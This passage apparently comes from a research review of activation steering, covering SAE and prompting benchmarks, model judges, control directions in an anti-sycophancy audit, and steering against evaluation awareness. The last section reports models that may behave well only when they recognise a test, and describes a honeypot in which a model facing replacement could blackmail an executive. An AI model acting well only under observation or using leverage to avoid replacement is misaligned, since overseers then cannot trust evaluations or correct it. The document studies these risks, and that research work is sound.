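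The clearest exception so far is the mathematics test by Cai and colleagues, in which CAA slightly outperformed prompting. The instruction "solve this correctly" gives a model little new information, so prompting helps less here than it does with an instruction like "mention the Golden Gate Bridge". A lead this small justifies more such comparisons but is not yet a case for steering.

### SAEs, feature choice or the concepts

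The AxBench scores point to a problem wider than sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Many readers took the paper's subtitle, which says that even simple baselines outperform SAEs, as a verdict on SAEs, but the difference of means, which involves no SAE, scored only 0.07 points better on average. Researchers compute these directions from texts that contain the concept, without checking how the model writes when the vector is added. ReFT-r1 also adds one direction, but its training includes that check, and it scored far better.

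Detecting a concept in a text is a different task from making a model produce it. AxBench's other test measures detection, and the difference of means was among the best methods on it. Neuronpedia labels also concern detection, since they describe the texts on which a feature is active. Taking the concepts from SAE labels guarantees that each concept has a feature with that label. This favours SAEs less than it might seem, because the label may be wrong or may not describe the feature's effect.

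Choosing features with labelled data does not by itself guarantee better steering. When Wu and colleagues picked the feature that best separated their positive and negative examples for each concept, the average score fell slightly. Jørgensen and Hansen also matched features to texts and got much better results, but they had larger sets of human-tagged posts and could drop any concept without a good match. It isn't clear how much each of these differences contributed. Running LoRA, prompting and SAE features on the same Stack Exchange tags, including those without a good feature, would separate the two effects.

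AxBench is best read as showing that SAE features, as people found them in early 2025 using automatic labels, were poor steering vectors. It doesn't show that SAEs contain no good ones. The result on prompting doesn't depend on this dispute, because prompting stayed ahead when Jørgensen and Hansen changed the features and concepts, and when others changed the training data and who wrote the prompts. All of these tests used Gemma 2, so they don't show how large the lead would be on other models.

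### Audit items

| Audit item | Wu and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered baseline | None in the result tables | None in the main comparison |
| Prompting baseline | Yes, with a prompt written for each concept | Yes, on the same tags and requests |
| Control direction | None among the 12 methods compared | None, though 100 random features each steered towards their own label |
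| Grading method | GPT-4o-mini, three grades combined by harmonic mean | The same scheme |
| Check of the judge against people | Five people, 30 steered replies each, correlation 0.58 | Small trial with students, no clear bias found |
| Exact model | Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, chat versions | Gemma-2-9B, chat version |
| Off-target cost | Fluency and relevance to the request only | Fluency and relevance to the request only |

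## Persona and style steering graded by model judges

Persona steering gives a model a character trait or a writing style, such as sycophancy, sarcasm or the voice of a pirate. Researchers usually grade the results with model judges. Comparisons with human raters suggest that judges usually detect a real change but can badly misjudge its size. In the most detailed comparison, the judge's estimate of the overall change was within 14% of the human raters' estimate, but only because its errors offset each other. It overestimated the change in two aspects of style and missed more than half of the change in a third.

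### How persona vectors work

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. Their method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) applied the method to writing styles in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. They used a strong language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to turn each description into instructions to show the trait, instructions to avoid it, and everyday questions such as what makes a good cup of coffee. The model they wanted to steer then answered the questions under both kinds of instruction.

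A judge scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. Answers written under the positive instructions stayed in the dataset only if they scored above 50, and the others only if they scored below 50. The persona vector is the average activation over the first group minus the average over the second. The activations come from whole answers rather than an answer letter, so the letter effect that Gao and colleagues found in CAA can't arise.

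Subtracting the vector should suppress a trait even if fine-tuning introduced it by accident. Researchers can also use the vector without steering, to monitor how strongly the trait shows up in the model's activations.

Chen and colleagues designed the 0-to-100 trait score, which OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini assigns. Subbiah and colleagues report that Chen's team found it correlated well with human judgments of evil, sycophancy and hallucination. This gives some reassurance about those three traits but little about onomatopoeia or rhyme, which Subbiah and colleagues scored with the same judge.

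Their study also used the judge for three tasks: filtering the examples behind each vector, helping to choose the steering strength, and grading the result. If the judge wrongly scored exclamation marks as emotional intensity, the filter would favour examples full of them, the vector would point towards them, and the final grade would reward them.

### Fifty behaviours and 36 writing styles

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) built vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and compared steering to a prompt of the form "You are [persona description]". GPT-4.1 graded the replies from 0 to 100. The table gives average trait scores for four of their five categories.

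| Category | Steering | Prompting Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. The large gaps in the last two rows fit that explanation. The small leads in the first two rows are weaker evidence for steering, because steered replies averaged only 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance to the question. Prompted replies averaged about 88 for coherence, and the two prompted models scored 78.6 and 82.4 for relevance.

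The comparison also lacks an unsteered score. Chat models already tend to be agreeable and conscientious, so part of the 90.8 for personality may not come from steering. It is unclear which model received the prompts, because the text names Llama 3.1 8B but a figure caption names LLaMA-2-70b.

Steering had one of its largest successes on hallucination, where it scored more than 60 points above prompting. But almost any damage to a model can make it less accurate. *How Far Can You Steer?* found that hallucination rose whether the vector was added or subtracted. Without a random-vector baseline, we can't tell how much of the 60 points came from damage alone.

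Subbiah and colleagues tested 36 vectors on two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. For each vector, they tried two layers and a range of strengths on five questions, and kept the setting with the highest trait score among those with an average coherence of at least 75. Formal tone, bullet points and rhetorical questions were among the ten most steerable styles on both models, while rhyme, screenplays and tweets were among the ten least steerable.

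Many of the styles were much weaker in emails and summaries written with the same vectors. Some of that drop may come from the measurement. GPT-4.1-mini graded answers to the everyday questions from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o graded the emails and summaries from −2 to 2. The settings were also the ones that scored best on five questions, so some had probably been lucky and would have scored lower on any new test.

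A stricter second judge can't be the whole explanation, because it would have lowered every score. Second-person narration and headers transferred badly on both models, but the tweet style became stronger. Grading both sets of texts with one judge would show how much of the loss is real.

Subbiah and colleagues' test of combined vectors is cleaner because they kept the judge and the questions the same. Applying two vectors at once lowered the average trait score by 16 to 40 points, depending on the model and how the vectors were combined. They measure this drop from a "baseline", their term for the score with each vector applied alone, not the unsteered score.

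### How a judge can create or hide an effect

A judge that is told which text is steered may be more likely to find the trait in that text, though the size of this effect is unknown. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) designed their test in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* to prevent it. Their judge, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, received a steered and an unsteered output in random order and had to pick the one that showed more of a given quality.

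Even a blinded judge might recognise steered text by its odd phrasing. Zeng and colleagues therefore chose at random whether to ask about the quality they had steered towards or its opposite, such as happy or sad, so a judge that always picked the stranger text would be right half the time. This scoring is still too generous to guessing, which scores 50%, because a tie counts as a failure and an honest "tie" scores 0%. The judge seems to have used ties properly, since vectors for left and right, which hardly worked, scored below 20% in most settings, even though the test included steering strengths high enough to break the output.

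A judge may also prefer text that resembles its own, which is a risk when it shares a model family with the model that wrote the data. *MetaSteer* notes that in steering research a single model often both generates and grades. Zeng and colleagues used an older Gemini model to write their contrasting sentences and test prompts. None of these studies isolates the effect by changing only the writer's family. The closest test is the AxBench rerun with DeepSeek as the writer, in which prompting still performed much better than the simple vectors.

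Judges can also reward words instead of behaviour. Zeng and colleagues tell their judge that an output that looks "odd, broken, or repetitive" can still clearly show the attribute, and they give repeating the trait as an example. By that standard, a reply that repeats the word "happy" fifty times would score higher than an ordinary cheerful paragraph. Bas and Novak also worry that their judge might score a caricature above a subtle and realistic portrayal, but they didn't test this.

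Zeng and colleagues scored fluency separately, which revealed a loss that the trait score doesn't measure. The trait score for text peaked at about 40% of the tested strength range, where fluency had already fallen to about three quarters of its unsteered level. Fluency collapsed at higher strengths.

Separate scores can still miss broken text if each is narrowly defined. The relevance prompt in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* covers only the topic, and the fluency prompt excludes relevance and "coherence with any broader context". A reply made of well-formed sentences on the right topic could contradict itself throughout and still get full marks on both. The fluency prompt in *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), a study of steering models away from toxic text, has nearly the same exclusions.

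Automatic measures can score broken text even less accurately than a judge does. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) steered diffusion language models, which refine all parts of a text together over many steps. They measured quality partly by perplexity, which is low when another model finds the text predictable. When they steered several attributes of the LLaDA model at constant strength, perplexity improved from 7.1 to 5.3 because the text became repetitive and therefore easier to predict. The judge's fluency score was more accurate, falling from 3.56 to 2.20 out of 5.

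Finally, leaving replies out can change an average. Bas and Novak treated refusals and replies for which the judge gave no clear number as missing. They don't report how many there were, so we can't tell how much this changed the published scores. Suppose 40 of 100 replies are refusals that would have scored 0, and the other 60 average 80. The mean is 48 with the refusals and 80 without them. In Bas and Novak's study, leaving out refusals could favour prompting if a prompt to be manipulative triggers more refusals than a vector does. When a study drops incoherent replies instead, the omission favours steering.

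### How people checked the judges

In the checks below, people judged different things and researchers measured agreement in different ways, so the numbers can't be ranked. Two of the studies haven't been discussed above. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used a Llama model to sort steered texts into categories. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) steered a model to write like a human user.

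| Study | People | Sample | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong and colleagues | 30 raters, six per text | 200 requests at four strengths, including zero | Rank correlation 0.80 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Three reviewers per pair, blinded | 320 pairs of steered and unsteered outputs | Cohen's kappa 0.62 |
| *MetaSteer* | One student | 50 outputs | Intraclass correlation 0.70 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Consensus of several people | Outputs from four models | 73% on fluency |
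| *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* | One annotator | Texts chosen partly by the judge's label | 94% |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching answers and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If the three possible answers were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and a kappa of 0.62 would mean the judge matched the human majority on about 75% of pairs. So the judge with the lowest number in the table may be about as good as the one with 73% agreement on fluency. But half of the 320 pairs were images, and Zeng and colleagues give no separate figure for text. Their judge's prompt also included ten human-labelled examples for each kind of output, much as Jørgensen and Hansen recommended for AxBench.

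The annotator behind the 94% result had instructions to follow exactly the same protocol and definitions as the judge. The agreement therefore shows that the judge applied the definitions as a person would, but not that the definitions capture the behaviour. Using a single annotator, as *MetaSteer* did, also makes it impossible to separate the judge's errors from one person's habits. This matters because people often disagree about steered text, as they did in AxBench's human check.

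The disagreements over fluency in the study by Zhou and colleagues may include many near misses, such as a grade of 3 instead of 4. They point out that most disagreements fell in the middle of the five-point scale, while the extremes, they say, decide whether an output passes their quality test. But the middle, where the judge was least reliable, is also where their steering methods differ. On LLaDA, where they used the judge instead of perplexity as the quality test, their own method scored 2.97 for fluency on single attributes and constant steering scored 2.56.

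*Breaking Bad Tokens* ran one judge three times on the same 250 texts, and the judge's fluency grades matched 87.6% of the time. This measures how repeatable the grades are, but a judge with a fixed bias could give the same grades every time.

### A user simulator graded by people and by a judge

Jeong and colleagues' study is the most informative of these because people and the judge graded the same texts at several steering strengths, so we can compare how their grades changed. Gao and colleagues made a similar comparison for CAA.

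Developers often test AI agents on simulated users, which are themselves language models. Simulated users tend to be wordy, polite and too cooperative. To correct this, Jeong and colleagues had Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on 720 conversations, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. The average difference in activations became the user role vector v, which they added as follows:

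h′ = h + α‖h‖ v/‖v‖

At α = 0.3, the added vector is 30% as long as the activation h. When asked to request help with flat-pack furniture, the unsteered model listed what the assistant should do, from reviewing the manual to organising the parts. The steered model wrote, "Hi, I need help assembling a piece of flat-pack furniture", and asked for guidance.

OpenAI's GPT 5 Mini and the human raters scored such requests from 1 to 5 on three aspects of style. A message scores high on information pacing when it holds back details instead of giving them all at once. The table compares α = 0 with α = 0.3.

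| Measure | People | Judge | Judge's change compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 2.29 to 4.15 | 1.80 to 4.18 | 28% larger |
| Informality | 2.18 to 3.32 | 1.02 to 1.50 | 58% smaller |
| Information pacing | 2.23 to 3.83 | 2.08 to 4.50 | 51% larger |
| Overall | 2.23 to 3.77 | 1.63 to 3.39 | 14% larger |

Human ratings rose by 1.54 points overall, and the judge's ratings rose by 1.76. With 50 requests at each strength and no error bars, the 14% difference could be noise. The judge's errors on informality and pacing are much larger, but they mostly cancel in the average. On informality alone, the judge's ratings showed less than half the effect that human ratings did.

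A rank correlation of 0.80 is compatible with all of this. Suppose that the judge's score J depends on the human score H like this:

J = a + bH

The correlation is perfect for any positive b, because J and H put the texts in the same order. In a steering effect, the constant a cancels but b does not:

ΔJ = bΔH

For the overall score, b is about 1.14. A correlation doesn't measure b, so researchers checking a judge should also report the average human and judge scores at each steering strength, as Jeong and colleagues do.

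In their main results, the judge gave steered requests an average informality score of 3.66, but in the sample that people checked, the same judge gave requests steered at the same layer and strength an average of 1.50. The main results used 100 task goals and the checked sample used 50, which seems too small a difference to explain the gap. The human check therefore doesn't support the larger informality result.

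Steering at the best layers also scored higher with the judge than a prompt asking for a user-like message. The human raters saw no prompted messages, so only the judge made this comparison. The judge underrates informal messages, so the result could be wrong if the prompted messages were mainly informal and the steered ones were mainly short.

A scale that treats more of a trait as always better has another weakness, because real users are only moderately terse and confused. In a second experiment, Qwen played a student struggling with mathematics. Real students expressed doubt in 33.7% of their messages, the unsteered model in 39.4% and the steered model in 57.2%, so steering moved the model further from real students on this measure. A separate judge, which compared whole conversations with real ones, scored the steered model only slightly higher than the unsteered one, at 2.73 versus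 2.61 out of 5. A prompt that described the student and gave the length of the real messages scored 3.50.

### When two judges agree

Many studies add a second or third judge instead of human raters. Agreement between judges shows that they respond to the same thing, which may or may not be the target behaviour. Suppose that two judges score each text as follows:

J₁ = T + B + E₁ and J₂ = T + B + E₂

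T is the true strength of the trait, B is a bias that both judges share, such as a liking for concept words, and E₁ and E₂ are separate random errors. If all of these are independent and the errors have equal variance, the correlation between the judges is:

r = (Var T + Var B) / (Var T + Var B + Var E)

If the true trait (T) and the shared bias (B) each have an invented variance of 1, and each judge's independent error (E) has an invented variance of 0.5, the judges correlate with each other at 0.80 but with the true trait at only 0.63. Removing the shared bias would lower their agreement to 0.67 and raise their correlation with the true trait to 0.82, so judges can agree more while scoring the trait less accurately.

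Averaging more judges has a similar limit, since it cancels random errors but not a bias that all the judges share. For one analysis, *MetaSteer* had six language models rate 150 cases. Averaging raised reliability from 0.41 for a single rater to 0.80 for the average of all six.

Judges can also agree overall while disagreeing about particular methods. *MetaSteer* compared judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on several ways of controlling a model. Across all methods, their agreement was 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It was 0.65 for prompting alone and 0.33 for DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The overall figure is high partly because judges can easily tell a method that works from one that fails. One judge was also consistently more lenient, especially towards DPO and prompting, although the ranking of methods stayed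 stable. Low agreement is a sign that at least one judge is unreliable, but judges that agree still need to be compared with people.

### Audit items

| Audit item | Bas and Novak | Subbiah and colleagues | Jeong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered baseline | None reported for trait scores | None reported, "baseline" means one vector alone | Yes |
| Prompting baseline | Yes, on Llama and a GPT-4 model | None | Yes, but not in the human check |
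| Control direction | None | None | Opposite direction only |
| Grading method | GPT-4.1, 0 to 100 | GPT-4.1-mini, 0 to 100, then GPT-4o, −2 to 2 | GPT 5 Mini, 1 to 5 |
| Check of the judge against people | None | None of their own, relied on checks by the judges' designers | 30 people, 200 requests, correlation 0.80 |
| Exact model | Llama 3.1 8B, base or chat version not stated | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, chat versions | Qwen 3.5 9B, chat version, with some tests on Granite 3.3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B |
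| Off-target cost | Large losses of coherence and relevance | Coherence score | Exaggerated doubt and mistakes, weaker match to individual user profiles |

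## Random and matched control directions in an anti-sycophancy audit

Few of the studies described so far tested whether a different vector would have worked as well as the one they built. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, ran that test on a vector meant to stop the chat model Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users who are wrong. They compared its average effect with those of 960 control directions. The vector clearly outperformed random directions, but it did not clearly outperform directions built from the same examples with scrambled labels. Many of the scrambled-label directions pointed nearly the same way as the vector, so this second result is hard to interpret. In three of four follow-up tests, steering helped when the user was wrong but did harm when the user was right.

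### What a gain over the unsteered model leaves open

If a steered model disagrees more often with a user's false claim, the vector may have made the model give more weight to the facts. It may also have disturbed the model enough to weaken whatever answer it preferred, pushed it towards a word that always marked the right answer in the training examples, or made it contradict users in general. Any of these raises the score over the unsteered baseline. The letter effect that Gao and colleagues found in some CAA vectors shows that such unintended effects can be large.

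Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that outputs alone can never single out one vector. For small steering strengths, the change in the model's output scores is roughly αJv, where the matrix J describes how sensitive the outputs are to each direction. If the outputs don't respond to some direction v₀, then Jv₀ = 0 and:

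J(v + v₀) = Jv

The vectors v and v + v₀ therefore have the same effect for infinitely many choices of v₀. In tests on two chat models, adding a random orthogonal vector to v changed scores for traits such as politeness by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average. But every vector in that test still contained v, so the result doesn't show that an unrelated vector would work. Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared v with vectors from a different extraction method, some of which pointed in very different directions, and again found only small differences in scores. That comparison included no unsteered score, so two vectors that did almost nothing would also look equivalent.

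### Why a random vector is easy to beat

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives this standard deviation as 0.016 to 0.020 for models with 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions. For Qwen3-14B, which has 5,120 dimensions, it is 0.014. A random control therefore tests only directions that are nearly at right angles to the steering vector.

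Random directions also tend to have little effect on a model's outputs. Turner and colleagues added a random vector as long as their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector to GPT-2-XL, and the completions changed little. The outputs changed noticeably only when the random vector was ten times as long. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that, in the smaller GPT-2 model, random directions resembling the differences between real activations changed the predictions more than fully random ones of equal length. A steering vector is itself a difference between real activations, so it may have a larger effect than a fully random vector of equal length, whatever concept it represents.

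A random control can mislead. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered a Qwen model to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense, and measured each vector's effect as a share of a reference gain. The intended vector reached 0.54 and a random vector of the same length reached 0.18, but three other vectors built from real activations, one of them for a different task, reached between 0.61 and 0.67. On English-to-Spanish translation in a Llama model, the intended vector reached 0.82 and none of the four comparison vectors exceeded 0.09. With only a random control, both intended vectors would have looked specific to their tasks.

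### Equal shifts on neutral prompts

Researchers usually give the control the same length as the steering vector. The comparison can still be unfair, because later layers respond much more strongly to some directions than to others. A random vector may have a smaller effect than the steering vector only because those layers barely respond to it.

Luo and colleagues instead gave every direction the same overall influence on the model's output. They ran Qwen on neutral prompts unrelated to sycophancy, with and without each direction, and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities over 16 tokens. Without looking at the sycophancy scores, they adjusted each direction's strength until the average divergence fell between 0.09 and 0.11.

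The mathematics shows what this holds constant. For a direction v applied at a small strength c, the divergence κ is approximately:

κ ≈ ½c² vᵀFv

Here F measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to a push in each direction. Solving for c and multiplying by the score's sensitivity to v gives the change in the behaviour score s:

Δs ≈ √(2κ) · vᵀ∇s / √(vᵀFv)

The gradient ∇s points in the direction that raises the score fastest. With κ fixed, a direction does well only if it changes the behaviour score a lot relative to how much it affects everything else.

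Matching controls by KL divergence can change a comparison considerably. In the truthfulness experiment by Li and colleagues, the random control changed the predictions far less than the steering vector did. Because the divergence grows with the square of the strength, a fair control would have needed to be roughly 3.7 times as strong. A weakness of KL matching is that the result depends on which prompts count as neutral and how many tokens the comparison covers.

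### Three families of controls

Luo and colleagues built their vector with CAA at layer 28, using the anti-sycophancy setting in which Panickssery and colleagues had reported mixed results. They measured the gap between the model's raw scores for the two answers on each of 128 test items. Steering shifted the average gap by 4.23 in the intended direction. They then tested 320 directions from each of three families.

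| Control family | How each direction is made | 95th percentile of effects | Controls above 4.23 | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A random number in every dimension | 2.35 | 0 | 0.0094 |
| Subspace | A random mix of the eight directions along which activations vary most | 3.84 | 0 | 0.0094 |
| Flipped pairs | CAA on the same pairs, after a coin toss for each pair decides whether to swap its two texts | 4.12 | 4 | 0.0156 |

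*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains, for a similar design, that different controls test different things. Steering with directions that resemble ordinary activations tests whether any typical direction moves the score. To test whether the procedure for building the vector can produce the effect without the concept, the vector is built from shuffled labels.

The preset threshold was a p-value below 0.01 after correction for three comparisons. The vector's average effect met this threshold against the random and subspace families but narrowly missed it against the flipped pairs. It would have passed if only two flipped-pair directions, rather than four, had been above 4.23.

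Luo and colleagues also required steering not to backfire badly on the items where it worked worst. For each direction, they took the seventh-lowest effect among the 128 items. This was −1.50 for the CAA vector, so at least seven items moved the wrong way by 1.50 or more. The vector failed this requirement against all three families, which made the complete verdict negative. The p-value for the random family, 0.969, implies that about 97% of the random directions did at least as well. A vector with large effects will often have large bad ones too, so this result is less bad than it sounds. They also didn't establish how often this requirement would reject a good vector.

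### Why the flipped-pair result is ambiguous

Of the flipped-pair directions, 25.3% had a cosine above 0.5 with the original vector, and nearly 5% had a cosine of at least 0.9, even though flipping pairs at random should remove the link between the vector and the concept. The four directions that exceeded the original vector's effect were close to being copies of it, with cosines of 0.80, 0.86, 0.87 and 0.93.

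Suppose, as an extreme case, that 100 pairs all have the same activation difference and the coin toss flips 45 of them. The 55 unflipped pairs outweigh the 45 flipped ones, so the average points in the same direction as the original vector, with a tenth of its length. Matching the KL divergence then scales it back to full strength. If the coin toss flips 55 pairs instead, the result is the opposite of the original vector.

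Real differences vary more than this. Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately:

A = √(mean of (dᵢ·u)²) / √(mean of ‖dᵢ‖²)

Here dᵢ is the activation difference for pair i, and u is the original vector scaled to length one. A is close to 1 if most of each difference lies along u, and close to 0 if very little does. For the Qwen vector, A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58, about 40 times that for random directions. The number of pairs cancels out of the formula, so collecting more examples doesn't reduce the standard deviation. It was at least 0.44 in all 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, though these came from only two related series of Qwen models.

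The test is therefore least informative for the vectors most likely to work. Braun linked reliable steering to agreement between pair differences, and that agreement also makes flipped-pair directions resemble the vector. Leaving the flipped averages at their natural, shorter length would make them easier to beat but would restore the unequal influence that KL matching was meant to remove.

Luo and colleagues kept their preset verdict because overlap with the vector doesn't invalidate the p-value. However, the p-value does depend on the assumption that, without the intended concept, either text in a pair could equally well have been the positive one. This is doubtful here because every positive answer began with "No" and every negative one with "Yes". Swapping the texts breaks the vector's link to "No" as well as to correcting the user. A vector that merely promoted "No" could therefore pass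 the flipped-pair test, so neither a pass nor a failure would have shown whether the vector acts through the intended concept.

*How Far Can You Steer?* used similar controls for seven behaviours in four chat models, with 20 directions per family. CAA exceeded the 97.5th percentile of random directions of equal length in 91% to 100% of its settings, depending on the model. It exceeded the same percentile of flipped-pair directions in 53% to 96% of settings, with the lowest figure on Llama 3.1. The paper reports that the flipped-pair directions had an average effect near zero, but this is weak evidence of specificity. Flipping produces a direction and its opposite equally often, so the average could be near zero even if every control steered strongly.

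### How close a control has to be

Among the 960 controls, random directions with the same KL divergence as the vector shifted the score by an average of 1.12 relative to the unsteered model, which is 26.5% of the vector's effect. Directions more similar to the vector had larger effects. Those with a cosine of about 0.3 produced 73% of the vector's effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.5 produced 85%.

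The direction still matters, since subtracting the vector instead of adding it moved the score by −3.90, which a general disturbance could hardly explain. But many directions only loosely related to the vector produced most of its effect. Outperforming random directions is therefore good evidence that the vector points in broadly the right direction, but not that it is the model's representation of sycophancy.

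Another experiment by Luo and colleagues supports this reading. They mixed a little of ∇s into directions at right angles to it. A mixture whose cosine with ∇s was only 0.15 shifted the score by 3.94, almost as much as the CAA vector, which had the same cosine. A small component that directly changes the measured score is therefore enough to produce most of the effect, whatever the rest of the vector contains.

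These comparisons cover one behaviour at one layer of one model. Luo and colleagues calculated the cosines after seeing the audit's results rather than assigning them in advance, so directions with a high cosine may differ from the rest in other ways too.

### Vectors that pass the test

A negative result would mean little if no vector could pass the test, so Luo and colleagues tested a vector that makes a model continue English text in French, a change that is easy to recognise. They used 512 items and 999 directions per family. The vector passed every part of the test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In Qwen, the average effect was 12.5, and even the 26th-lowest of the 512 effects was 7.17, so steering worked on nearly every item. A vector for making text less toxic passed in DeepSeek but failed in Qwen.

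These results show that the test can be passed, but they don't fully calibrate the sycophancy audit. The new tests flipped exactly half of the pairs in each block of 16, whereas the audit flipped each pair by an independent coin toss. All three passes also depend on the assumption that either text in a pair was equally likely to be the positive one, and none holds up in a sensitivity check that lets those odds reach just 1.1 to 1.

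### New facts and users who are right

Luo and colleagues next used claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, with 512 examples for building vectors and 1,024 others for testing them. Steering did not reliably improve the share of correct choices in any of the three models. It raised the average gap between the answers by 0.37 in Qwen, but did not reliably improve the gap in DeepSeek and moved it slightly in the wrong direction in Google's Gemma-3-27B.

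A more informative test used 64 facts from OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. Each fact appeared in two prompts, one from a user who had it wrong and one from a user who had it right. A vector that makes a model stick to the facts should improve its answers to the first user without worsening its answers to the second. Luo and colleagues scored the Qwen and DeepSeek vectors using the model's scores for complete answer choices and its likelihood of continuing with a correct statement.

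Steering raised the score when the user was wrong in all four combinations of model and measure, and lowered it when the user was right in three of them. In DeepSeek, for example, the answer-choice score rose by 0.31 with wrong users and fell by 0.29 with correct ones. Luo and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with a general tendency to oppose the user. The exception was Qwen's answer-choice score, but Qwen's accuracy with wrong users still fell from 79.7% to 78.1%.

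The three control families could not show whether a vector made the model more truthful or only more contrary, because either kind of vector can outperform random directions. Adding test cases in which the user is right would probably be more useful than adding more control directions.

### Free text and the failed judge

Luo and colleagues also had both models reply to the same 128 prompts, and three people rated the replies. The table shows the change in the share that stated the correct fact.

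| Model | User was wrong | User was right |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +17.2 points | +3.1 points |
| Qwen3-14B | +1.6 points | 0 |

DeepSeek's gain with wrong users was 11 of the 64 facts, with a 99% lower bound of 4.7 points. It had no large loss with correct users, so it met both preset conditions. Qwen's gain with wrong users was one fact. Qwen had done better than DeepSeek on the answer-choice scores, so those scores were again a poor guide to what a model writes. A 64-token limit cut off nearly all the replies, so the finding may not extend to longer answers.

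To compare these gains with the full set of controls, Luo and colleagues needed grades for 246,528 replies. That was far too many for people to grade, so they used Gemma-3-27B as the judge and checked it against the human ratings of 1,368 replies, including steered and control ones. Its macro-F1 was 0.562, below the 0.80 they had required.

An F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it uses a label with how many of the true cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages this score over all labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. This matters because people marked 1,141 of the replies as factually correct. A judge that called every reply correct would have agreed with them 83% of the time but found no errors. Gemma's F1 was zero on at least one of the main labels. Ambiguous replies can't be the reason, since all three raters agreed on whether each reply was true.

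Luo and colleagues therefore treated the judge's grades as exploratory. In those grades, steering lowered the share of DeepSeek replies that were good in every respect from 92.2% to 85.9%, and the typical control direction did slightly better than the steering vector. If the judge had been reliable, these results would have cast doubt on DeepSeek's human-rated gain. Human raters found a real improvement over the unsteered model, but we don't know whether a random direction would have produced it too.

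### Audit items

| Audit item | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Unsteered baseline | Yes, in every test |
| Prompting baseline | None |
| Control direction | Random, subspace and flipped-pair directions, 320 of each in the main audit, all with matched KL divergence |
| Grading method | Answer scores and accuracy, then human ratings and a model judge for free text |
| Check of the judge against people | Three people, 1,368 replies, macro-F1 0.562 against a required 0.80 |
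| Exact model | Qwen3-14B in the main audit, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Gemma-3-27B in some later tests, all chat models |
| Off-target cost | KL divergence on neutral prompts held near 0.1, lower scores with correct users in three of four tests, no test of general abilities |

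## Steering models to stop noticing that they are being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because of this awareness, the results make it look safer than it is. Developers have therefore begun to steer models against evaluation awareness to see whether the good behaviour persists. Anthropic found that some of its Claude models misbehaved more often when steered this way. It isn't clear that reduced evaluation awareness was the reason, because in a replication on another model, a vector about the position of a book on a shelf reportedly changed behaviour as much as the intended vector did. The best evidence for the method comes from *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, in which Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a model whose behaviour outside tests they already knew.

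### Why developers steer against evaluation awareness

Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, found low rates of deception but could not rule out that this was partly because the model recognised that it was being tested (Fortune, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned the test too often for the results to be reliable.

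Reading a model's output catches only the awareness that it puts into words. Steering could also suppress awareness that the model never mentions. The evaluator steers the model away from test-like text and towards realistic text during a scenario, and counts how often the model misbehaves. A rough formula for the change in misbehaviour is:

ΔB = βΔE + δ

Here ΔE is the change in evaluation awareness, β is how strongly misbehaviour depends on awareness, and δ is everything else the vector does to behaviour. Developers want to know βΔE. They can measure ΔB, but they can only estimate ΔE from what the model writes or from imperfect readings of its activations. They need control directions to estimate δ.

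### Anthropic's experiments on Claude

Anthropic published an experiment of this kind in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report released with the model, and similar ones in its later cards for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Many of the tests are honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The best known comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*. In it, the model handles email for a fictional company, learns that an executive plans to replace it, and finds evidence of his affair that it could use for blackmail.

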